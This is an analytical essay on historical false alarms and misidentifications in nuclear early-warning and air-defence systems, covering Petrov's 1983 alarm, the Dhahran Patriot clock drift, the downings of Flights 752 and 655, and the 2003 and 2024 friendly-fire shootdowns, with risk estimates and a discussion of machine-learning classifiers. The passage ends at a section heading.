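Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the bunker south of Moscow, had to judge whether the warning was genuine. According to Chatham House, a British policy institute, readings from other Oko satellites matched the first warning, and his console showed the highest level of reliability. The matching readings were weaker evidence than they seemed, because satellites of the same design could produce the same error. The designers had spread the satellites over several orbits partly to keep sunlight from blinding them all at once, but they all shared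 the same software.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alarm. He expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles and to come from more than one base. He knew the military had rushed the system into service, and he had spent weeks debugging its main computer. Even the high reliability rating looked suspicious to him, since the system should not have been able to give it in those conditions. Podvig's history adds, as a further reason for doubt, that the Soviet Union had designed the system to detect a massive attack and never required it to detect isolated launches.

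Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. Soviet radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, however, so they would have shown nothing for the first half of the flight even in a real attack. Petrov said in one interview that he reported a false alarm after two minutes, which was too early for the radar data to support him. He did not relax until the missiles should already have landed.

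Stanislav Petrov later put the odds that the 1983 warning was real at 50/50. The small number of missiles was probably his best evidence of a false alarm, though the same reasoning would have misled him in 1979, when the simulated attack was as large as planners expected a real one to be.

### Whether Petrov prevented a war

*The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), published by the Russian research institute PIR Center, disputes the popular account that one man alone kept the alarm from leading to nuclear war. It relies heavily on a retired general, Vasily Lata, who says that the satellites were still on trial and not yet part of the system for controlling nuclear forces. Podvig, however, dates their entry into combat service to 1982. PIR Center's stronger argument is that the main warning centre would have checked the alarm against other sensors before passing it to the leaders who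 could order retaliation.

The Soviet Union was also probably not ready to launch on warning in 1983. Its plans relied on retaliating after nuclear explosions on its territory. If every level of command had believed the alarm, the likely result would have been a preliminary command to ready the forces to carry out a launch order. Specialists who take this view still think Petrov made the right call under great pressure.

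These further checks make it unlikely that a different report from Petrov would have started a war by itself, but it could have made the situation much more dangerous. The warning may have gone to the General Staff automatically, and Petrov's account suggests that officers there were calling him for more information. If he had confirmed the attack, they would have received a validated warning less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that Soviet forces had mistaken for a US spy plane. Petrov was convinced that any of his colleagues would have confirmed the attack.

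In 1984, the Soviet Union added a satellite in geostationary orbit, where it stays above the same point on the equator, over the Atlantic. Like the earlier satellites, it watched the missile fields at a grazing angle, but from a different direction, so the sun could not dazzle them all at the same time. Forden and colleagues see this addition as consistent with their explanation of the alarm. But the Soviet Union had registered that orbital position in 1981, so the alarm may only have sped up an existing plan. The new satellite also kept the system from losing all coverage when others broke down, as they often did. Engineers also changed the software, and in 1991 the Soviet Union launched its first satellite reportedly able to detect missiles against the Earth's surface.

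### A research rocket mistaken for a missile

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The Russian radar at Olenegorsk, in the Arctic, detected the rocket, but its operators misidentified it. The rocket's radar signature resembled a Trident's, an American submarine-launched missile, and it was much larger than earlier Norwegian research rockets. Chatham House reports that Russian officers considered whether it might be a single missile meant to blind their radars with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger attack. A small number of missiles was therefore less reassuring to them than it had been to Petrov.

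Norway had sent Russia a letter a month earlier giving the launch site, the range of possible dates and the areas where parts of the rocket should fall. Accounts differ on whether the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass the letter on to the military or it got lost in the post. A 1988 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, but did not cover scientific rockets.

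Many accounts say that President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase within minutes, but others say that officials staged this the next day to show that the armed forces were ready. The Oko satellites were covering the American land-based missile fields, which gave Russian officers evidence against a mass attack from there. But the satellites' designers had deliberately excluded submarine launches from the system's mission, so it could not rule out a Trident missile. Chatham House found that Russia and Norway still had no direct notification centre like those that Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987.

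### What a second kind of sensor can catch

A second kind of sensor can correct a mistake by the first, but in several of these cases the error arose elsewhere.

| False alarm | Where the error arose | Could a second kind of sensor expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Processing of a real radar echo | Yes, but the United States had no warning satellites in service yet |
| NORAD, 1979 | Simulated data in the warning computer | Only if staff checked the sensors directly |
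| NORAD, June 1980 | Messages leaving the warning centre | Only if staff checked the sensors directly |
| Oko, 1983 | Infrared data and the software that read it | Yes, but radar needed about 15 minutes |
| Norway, 1995 | Identity of a real rocket | Not fully, as the satellites did not cover submarine launches |

In 1979 and 1980, the satellites and radars were working properly. The faults were in equipment that handled their data afterward, so a rule such as "act only if the display shows warnings from both satellites and radars" could have failed if the false data had imitated both. Staff needed a way to see the original readings without relying on that equipment. In 1995, the best evidence was already in a letter that the radar operators never saw.

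### Estimating the risk of inadvertent war

In an inadvertent nuclear war, a country launches what it wrongly believes is a counterattack. Barrett and colleagues modelled this with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident down into the events that must combine to cause it. False alarms arrive at random, at a constant average rate. An alarm causes a war only if staff escalate it to national leaders and the leaders decide to launch. For each route to war:

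yearly rate of war = serious false alarms per year × chance of escalation × chance of launch

The model adds the rates of three kinds of false signal: serious alarms, lesser alarms that staff fail to resolve in time during a crisis, and terrorist nuclear attacks that look like a strike by the other country. Using US data from 1977 to 1983, it assumes between 43 and 255 lesser alarms a year in each country, and either no serious alarms or two. The most likely rate of US–Russian crises is one every 50 years, each lasting 13 to 30 days. The model ran 10,000 times with different values drawn from these ranges.

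The average estimate was a 2% chance of war per year, and the median was 0.9%. On the assumption that leaders would never launch during a calm period, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%, with a 90% interval from 0.001% to 5%. Terrorist attacks contributed far less than ordinary false alarms. The model also estimated the benefit of keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coast, which gives its leaders more time, and of covertly lowering the alert level half of the time.

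| Precaution | Median yearly chance, launch possible at any time | Median yearly chance, launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines away | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries do so | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert level half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries do so | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The model's comparisons are more useful than its absolute figures. It assumes that Russian warning systems are roughly equivalent to American ones and that alarm rates have not changed since 1983. It also treats false alarms as independent, although one faulty chip caused three within ten days in 1980. The model counts every serious alarm that staff handled safely as evidence that they will handle the next one safely, so it estimates a higher chance of escalation per alarm for a system with fewer false alarms. Cutting the number of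 alarms therefore reduces the estimated risk by less than one would expect.

The estimated chance that leaders would launch in a calm period is based only on the Norwegian rocket incident, and it is unclear if Yeltsin ever had to decide whether to launch. Excluding this case would raise the estimate from one-third to one-half, but it would also lower the estimated frequency of alarms that reach a national leader.

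The historical record is also a weak test of the result. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war would justify rejecting only estimates that put the average chance above 8% a year. If the true chance were 2% a year, the chance of going 37 years without such a war would still be 47%.

### Machine learning in early warning

Machine learning might help distinguish missiles from things that look like them. Developers could train it on many harmless events, such as the thousands that led to routine conferences at NORAD. Forden and colleagues noted in 2000 that Russia had built an "enviable database of natural phenomena" since the 1983 alarm. A classifier trained on such records could learn which combinations of season, sun angle and cloud produce false signals.

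Software could also give leaders more time. Based on figures from Barrett and colleagues, about 40% of false alarms would still be unresolved after three minutes, the time that a submarine launch might allow. If software halved the average time needed to resolve an alarm, that share would fall to about 18%. This would be as large an improvement as doubling the time leaders have to decide, provided that planners did not use the time saved to shorten the decision.

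The main difficulty in training a system to recognise a large nuclear attack is that no real examples exist, so developers would have to simulate one. Test launches provide data only on single missiles. Operators probably tested the first Oko satellites by observing American test launches from California. The software behind the 1979 alarm simulated a mass attack, and a classifier trained on similar simulations would probably have identified it as real with high confidence.

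Early-warning systems can also make errors in conditions they were not designed for. In 1983, the computer gave its highest reliability rating to an arrangement of sun and cloud that its designers had not prepared it for. The rocket Norway launched in 1995 was larger than its earlier ones. A classifier that was not trained on such a rocket may assign it to the most similar class in its training data, which in this case could be a Trident. Chatham House points out that programmers could write Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles into an algorithm, but could not foresee every situation. If the algorithm had a fixed rule that five missiles cannot be an attack, an enemy could also disguise an attack by launching only five.

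A simple program that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with its incoming data could have caught the fault that caused the June 1980 alarm, and NORAD added one afterwards. Better classification would not have prevented the alarm, because the sensors had reported nothing to classify.

The Soviet Union automated part of the launch decision as well as the warning. The National Security Archive describes Perimeter, a system developed in the 1980s in case an American strike killed the country's leaders. If certain conditions were met, such as nuclear explosions and loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. Judging whether these conditions were met also required state estimation. A communications failure can look the same as the loss of the leadership, so the system depended heavily on detecting the explosions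 correctly.

Several nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but these pledges still allow them to automate the warnings those humans rely on. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether automation made false alarms rarer. Barrett and colleagues noted in 2013 that NORAD had not released its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

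## Wrong clocks, wrong bearings and confused tracks in air defence

An air defence crew may have less than a minute to check a warning, while staff who handled nuclear false alarms usually had several. The crew relies on computers to work out when each radar echo arrived, which direction it came from and which aircraft it belongs to. If any of these is wrong, the system can assign a valid echo to the wrong position or the wrong aircraft. Such errors contributed to the deaths of 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia in 1991, 176 people on a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 and 290 people on an Iranian airliner in 1988. None of the investigations blamed a radar's inability to detect its target.

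### A slow clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran. It killed 28 people and wounded 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot missile defence system did not fire at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the timekeeping of one battery's computer, which had been running for over 100 hours. Engineers had designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe, and expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours at a time. In Saudi Arabia, crews used it to guard fixed sites against much faster missiles.

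The Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next and processes only the echoes from the range gate, a small area around that point. An object inside the gate counts as a confirmed Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the missile's echo can still reach the radar, but the computer discards it.

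The prediction depends on the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the software had to multiply the count by one-tenth to get seconds. One-tenth has no exact binary form, just as one-third has no exact decimal form, and the computer could hold only 24 bits. GAO's figures fit a fraction cut off after 23 binary places, with the remaining bit used for the sign:

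stored value of one-tenth = 838,860 / 2²³ = 0.09999990463

error per tick = 0.1 − 0.09999990463 = 0.00000009537 s

ticks in 100 hours = 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000

clock error = 3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 = 0.3433 s

shift of the range gate = 0.3433 s × 2,000 m/s = 687 m

GAO's table of shifts implies a speed of 2,000 m/s. Elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as about 3,750 mph, or 1,676 m/s, which would make the shift about 575 m.

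| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 m | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 m | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 m | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 m | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 m | 250% |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once its range gate had shifted by 50%. The battery passed that point after about 20 hours, and by the time of the attack the shift was five times as large.

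A clock that loses one second every 12 days would have been harmless if the software had used it consistently, because the prediction needs only the time between two moments. If both times had been slow in the same proportion, the difference between them would have been wrong by about a millionth of a second for each second elapsed, and a Scud travels only 2 mm in a millionth of a second. GAO's figures imply that the whole accumulated error entered the prediction, which would happen if the software converted one of the times more precisely than the other.

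The Army had two weeks to act. US commanders had decided not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared causing a shutdown, but Israeli commanders used them. On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing the 20% shift after eight hours. Officials could have calculated the 20-hour limit from this by simple proportion, but they did not, because they assumed that other users did not run their batteries that long. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February, they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not specify how long. The battery's 100-hour run began around the same time.

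Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. One restart in the 20 hours before the attack would have kept the gate close enough to follow the Scud, although it would not have guaranteed an interception. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the new software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. GAO found that it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

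### A misaligned launcher near Tehran

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed US troops. It expected the United States to strike back, so the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) placed mobile air defence units around Tehran, but Iran kept the airspace over the city open. At 6:12 a.m., Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran's main airport, and within three minutes an IRGC unit hit it with a missile. All 176 people on board died.

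The unit was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and short-range missiles. Its radar measures direction relative to the vehicle, so the system must know which way the vehicle is facing before it can show a target's direction on the ground. If its idea of north is wrong, every target's direction is wrong by the same angle:

displayed bearing = true bearing + misalignment

Iran's final report put the misalignment at 105°. The airport lay southeast of the unit, at a bearing of roughly 135°, so a departing airliner would have appeared to the southwest, at about 240°. Iraq lay in that direction, and Iran's forces expected an American attack from there.

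Iran's earlier report gave slightly different figures, which Binnie reports in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* as a misalignment of 107° and an apparent direction of 52°. The 52° figure makes sense only as the airliner's apparent heading, because an object coming from the southwest flies northeast. Subtracting 107° gives a true heading of 305°, which matches the airliner's northwesterly course.

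A misalignment rotates the whole picture but leaves distances, speeds and heights unchanged. The airliner was flying towards the unit, and the display still showed it approaching. As with any constant bias, further readings from the same radar would not have revealed the error.

Experts consulted for the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) said that the rotation should not have affected how the operator perceived the aircraft's speed or vertical movement, so it should not have made a climbing airliner look like a descending missile. They did not know how precisely the unit displayed altitude or whether it had a working IFF system. Russian IFF equipment may be unable to interrogate civilian transponders, because the two use different radio bands. The Tor-M1 has a camera that might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark, but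 Iran has not said whether the operator used it.

### Iran's account and Canada's objection

Iran blames the operator. It says the crew moved the unit 100 metres at 4:54 a.m. and failed to realign it with north. The unit stayed on standby until 6:07, five minutes before the airliner took off. The operator detected a target at 6:13:56 and tried to report it to a coordination centre 23 seconds later, but the message never arrived. After another 20 seconds without a reply, he fired a missile, against a standing order to wait for approval, and fired a second 30 seconds later.

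The military had approved the flight's departure, so the coordination centre was well placed to spot the alignment error. Binnie notes that it might have done so if it had received the message. Iran has not fully explained why the message did not get through. An IRGC general suggested that the network was overloaded or jammed, but Canada's investigators found no evidence of jamming.

Canada's main objection is that the unit's commanders should have found the misalignment much earlier. Nine flights had left the airport that morning before Flight 752, four of them after the unit's reported move. If the operator was tracking these flights, each would have appeared to come from the wrong direction, and comparing the operator's tracks with the commanders' own picture would have exposed the error.

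This objection depends on whether the unit's radar was on. The last of the four flights left at 5:39, so if the unit was on standby until 6:07, Flight 752 may have been the first departing airliner it saw after the move. The Government of Canada considers the standby claim implausible, because Iran's air defences were on their highest alert and, according to the same IRGC general, had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles. It also doubts that a 100-metre move would normally require a realignment. These arguments are reasonable, but they rest on how such units usually operate, because Iran has not released the unit's recordings.

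Canada's investigators had no evidence to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without permission, and found no sign that anyone had planned the attack. Fox and Van Themsche (2021), in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, called the misalignment a plausible explanation but said Iran had provided no evidence for it. They also criticised Iran for leaving military supervision out of its investigation. The misalignment is therefore the most likely cause of the wrong bearing, but outsiders can't tell how it arose or how many chances the commanders had to correct it.

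### A stray IFF reply on USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Airbus left 27 minutes late on a scheduled flight to Dubai and stayed within its civilian air corridor. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter diving to attack them and shot it down seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

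Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which compared testimony from the ship's crew with tapes from its Aegis combat system. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily from take-off and its transponder sending only one identification code, 6760, in Mode III. Both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III, whereas Mode II is military.

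The F-14 label probably came from another aircraft's Mode II reply. When the airliner took off, the crew member in charge of identification selected it on his display and aimed a separate IFF readout at the area around Bandar Abbas. The readout did not follow the selected aircraft and had to be moved by hand, but he left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew out of the area it covered. The gate at Dhahran also no longer covered its target, but there the gate itself had drifted. The readout showed a Mode II reply with code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

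Fogarty thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals unusually far. Nobody could confirm which aircraft sent it. The ship's main computer, which matched IFF replies to tracks, never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

One crew member challenged the aircraft again after the F-14 report and received only a Mode III reply. The reply was read correctly, but the crew kept the F-14 label. This second reply removed the main reason for calling the aircraft an F-14, although it did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, since military aircraft can also use Mode III.

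### What is known about the track number

The tapes also show that the airliner's track number changed. *Vincennes* first tracked it as 4474. A minute later, the frigate USS *Sides* reported the same aircraft as 4131 over the ships' shared data link. The cruiser's computer correctly matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. At 06:51 UTC, the British destroyer HMS *Manchester* used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 nautical miles away. At 06:52, someone on *Vincennes* selected 4474 for five seconds. The display would have shown the friendly aircraft, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots.

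*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history written for the US Navy, says that the cruiser's captain, William Rogers, asked about track 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots. This would explain why the crew believed that the airliner was diving, but Fogarty's timeline does not include the exchange. It establishes that a crew member looked up the old number, but not that anyone told Rogers the result. A single altitude reading also cannot show a descent, though five seconds of changing readings might.

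Fogarty also concluded that there had been no crossover of tracks on the data link, meaning that no two aircraft carried the number 4131 at the same time. Someone could still have used the old number by mistake.

Cox's version is supported by two crew members who recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots, close to the friendly aircraft's 448 and well above the airliner's 380 or so. But both also recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which does not fit the friendly aircraft. Fogarty traced another crew member's memory of that altitude to the airliner's fall, 33 seconds after the missile hit. The system also dropped the friendly aircraft's track 40 seconds after the lookup, so it was gone by about 06:53:45, roughly when Rogers began to hear that the airliner was descending. The old track number may have given the crew the idea of a fast, diving aircraft, but it cannot account for the reports that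 followed.

### Reports of a descent that never happened

Those reports came mainly from a petty officer who called out the aircraft's range and altitude over an internal voice circuit. His display should have shown the aircraft climbing. Medical experts advising Fogarty suggested that, under stress, the petty officer had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

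Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer may have mixed up range and altitude, or given only the range, which others took for altitude. As the airliner approached, its range fell from 16 to 10 nautical miles while its altitude rose from about 11,000 to 13,000 feet. The numbers were similar enough to confuse, and anyone who heard "fourteen, twelve, ten" as thousands of feet would have thought the plane was diving steeply. The investigation could not establish which explanation was right.

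Rogers could not easily check the altitude himself, because the large screen in front of him did not display it. The officer advising him on air defence had it on his own console but did not look. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he testified. Unlike people showing automation bias, the crew trusted one another over a machine that was right.

US commanders disagreed about how much this mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as a threat even without the F-14 label, since it was approaching from a military airfield and not answering warnings. He doubted that the altitude reports were decisive. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty judged that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied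 only on the ship's computer.

Crist and Fogarty have the better argument. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off, partly because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals expected of a fighter. He was still weighing the evidence, and a steady climb would have counted against an attack. The airliner didn't answer the ship's warnings, but this was weak evidence because its pilot was busy talking to air traffic control and probably not listening to the emergency frequency.

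Cox writes that David Carlson, captain of the nearby *Sides*, saw the aircraft climbing and judged it to be an airliner. He did not tell *Vincennes* because he assumed that the more advanced ship had a better picture. According to Fogarty's more cautious timeline, Carlson judged the aircraft harmless partly because its course would not bring it close to *Sides*, which would have been less reassuring to Rogers. On *Vincennes*, an officer stood up and suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, but the aircraft's label did not change.

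Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF readout follow the selected aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays.

### Which checks could have worked in time

| Error | Check that would have exposed it | Time available |
|---|---|---|
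| Dhahran: slow clock | Comparing the range gate's position with the missile's, using recorded data | 14 days after the Israeli data arrived |
| Flight 752: wrong bearing | Comparing the unit's bearing for an airliner with that of another radar | Over an hour if the radar was on, otherwise 43 seconds |
| Flight 655: stray IFF reply | Aiming the IFF readout at the aircraft and asking again | About four minutes |
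| Flight 655: old track number | Checking the position shown for 4474 | About two minutes |
| Flight 655: false descent | Reading the altitude on a console | 20 to 30 seconds |

Checking the clock and the bearing required a reference from outside the system. The Patriot computed its search window from the faulty time, and the Tor-M1 displayed every target in the same rotated frame, so neither crew was likely to notice the error on its own screen. For the Patriot, outside evidence arrived well before the failure, and even without a diagnosis, a routine restart every few hours would have prevented it. Restarting addressed only the clock error. In 2003, Patriot batteries mistook friendly aircraft for missiles because of a classification problem.

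On *Vincennes*, the computer already had the aircraft's correct altitude and IFF code, and checking either would have taken a few seconds. But the same few people were also fighting a gun battle, and Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The crew needed the screen Rogers was watching to show the aircraft's altitude and whether it was climbing or descending.

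The Tor-M1 operator had the least time and, once his message failed, no outside reference. By Iran's account, he could still have avoided shooting down the airliner, without finding the alignment error, by following his orders to hold fire until someone answered.

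## Friendly aircraft mistaken for missiles

An air defence system can measure an object's position, speed and height correctly and still be wrong about what the object is. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot system labelled two friendly aircraft as missiles, and Patriot missiles shot both down, killing three people. In December 2024, the crew of the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two fighters returning to a US carrier, mistaking both for cruise missiles.

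### How a flight path becomes a label

The system's software classifies an object by comparing its radar track with criteria for each class. A ballistic missile falls steeply and very fast, while many cruise missiles fly low and level. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's signal, so it descends fast towards the radar. The system also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder can answer.

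Missiles of the same class vary, so designers set wide limits on speed, height and angle to avoid missing any. A jet coming in to land near a radar can fall within these limits because it is also fast, descending and heading roughly towards the radar.

Suppose an aircraft fails to answer IFF on 1% of friendly sorties (single flights by one aircraft), and its flight path matches a missile's at some point on 1%. If the two are unrelated, both happen on one sortie in 10,000, and the system reports a missile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the 2003 campaign, and Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The system would therefore report about four false missiles in addition to the nine real ones. Only about 69% of its missile labels would be correct, even though it classified 99.99% of friendly sorties correctly.

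| Friendly sorties that fail to answer IFF | Friendly sorties that match a missile's path | False missiles in 41,000 sorties | Chance that a reported missile is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 96% |
| 1% | 1% | 4 | 69% |
| 1% | 5% | 21 | 31% |
| 5% | 5% | 103 | 8% |

These rates are only illustrative, but the real outcome was similar. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, and crews may have seen other false labels without firing. The two failures can also occur together, since battle damage might both disable a transponder and force an unusual approach.

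The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, noted that about 60 Patriot fire units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could kill someone. If each unit had observed every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, or one shootdown per 1.2 million. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal a fault that rare.

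### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem airbase in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a US Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew fired, and both airmen in the Tornado died.

According to McCarthy's *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), the RAF's board of inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and that the Tornado's descent met them. The board wanted criteria that fitted the threats known to be in Iraq. The British report said the criteria "should have been much tauter", according to Flight International (2004).

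The crew was also allowed to fire because the aircraft had been labeled an anti-radiation missile. Patriot crews had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but they were allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, even when cut off from headquarters. The Defense Science Board's public summary mentions no Iraqi attack with such a missile, and if there were none, every such label in the campaign was false.

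The Tornado's IFF had passed a check on the ground, and the evidence suggests that the navigator checked its switches in flight. The board concluded that the IFF had probably lost power, a fault that might not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The RAF had procedures for flying without IFF, but a crew unaware of the fault had no reason to follow them.

The battery could query aircraft in the encrypted Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought this made a misidentification more likely. But if the Tornado's whole transponder had lost power, it would not have replied in either mode, so the missing codes probably made no difference.

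Investigators described the battery as operating autonomously, meaning that it had no direct link to battalion headquarters. The crew still decided whether to fire. Their communications equipment was on its way from the United States, and they relied on a radio relay through another battery, so they could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. The board found that the software might have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

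US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, attributed the misidentification to the transponder. It found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board did not blame the crew either, but it gave a fuller explanation. Some transponders will always fail, and this failure led to a shootdown only because the criteria were broad, the rules were permissive and the crew was isolated.

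The loss of the US F/A-18 is harder to reconstruct. The Patriot system classified it as a ballistic missile, and its pilot died. The Defense Science Board's full report is secret, and its summary does not explain the misclassification. It states only that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

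The Defense Science Board still judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles, because none of the nine caused damage. The system's largely automatic operation suited the heavy missile attacks it might have had to face. In Iraq, however, friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The Board recommended fixing Mode 4, which had already performed badly in many exercises, and improving the exchange of data between air defence systems. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for operators.

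### USS Gettysburg

*Gettysburg* directed air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had tried to attack US Navy forces there more than 200 times since October 2023. On 21 December 2024, the carrier's aircraft struck targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the carrier group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time. A report of a cruise missile was therefore much more plausible here than a report of an anti-radiation missile had been over Kuwait.

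The crew had poor information about the aircraft around them. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators on the ship's intermittent IFF faults, which included stale data, missing replies in the newer encrypted Mode 5, and a failure to match replies with tracks shared by other ships. The people on watch did not know that the system was down. When IFF is down, no aircraft appears to reply, so a missing reply is no longer even weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. To interpret a missing reply, the crew needed to know whether their own equipment was working.

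Other sources of evidence were also unreliable. Link 16, the data link over which US ships and aircraft share positions and identities, had been failing for weeks. It went down at about 6 p.m. that evening and came back just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the shooting. The ship had also reduced its main radar's coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An E-2D radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. Meanwhile, a new shift was taking over in the ship's combat information centre, where the crew track aircraft and direct weapons.

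According to Air Force Times, the crew also wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Commanders had kept more jets in the air to defend the ships, a change that surprised the cruiser's captain. This belief may have done as much damage as the faulty equipment. A crew certain that no friendly aircraft are flying will take anything that approaches for an enemy, whatever its speed or height. The system tagged the two returning jets as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

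Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. UTC, *Gettysburg* fired two missiles. The first hit an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other aircraft, just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet, whose pilot had accelerated. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

At 11:25, a lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly symbols on an object that someone had labelled a cruise missile, so at least one screen showed the correct identity. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the staff's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to stop. An order within seconds might have prevented the second launch, but one that came after five minutes could only have protected aircraft that the cruiser had not yet fired at.

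### What the Navy found and repaired

Investigators held the captain responsible. They called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, and said that action at multiple levels could have prevented it. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blamed a lack of joint training, weak cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that too few people challenged mistakes.

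*Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned exercise from ten days to two. The cruiser took no part in planning the strikes, and many of its crew did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

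The Aviationist also reports that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' statement, quoted by TWZ, which lists the condition of the IFF and the data link among the circumstances. The most consistent reading is that the equipment failed to identify the jets as friendly, people then wrongly identified them as missiles, and the captain decided to fire. There is no published finding that AI made the identification.

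The IFF fault affected ships across the fleet because it came from the Aegis combat system's software. By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives. Officials said the software repairs were still under way.

### Why the lessons of 2003 did not prevent it

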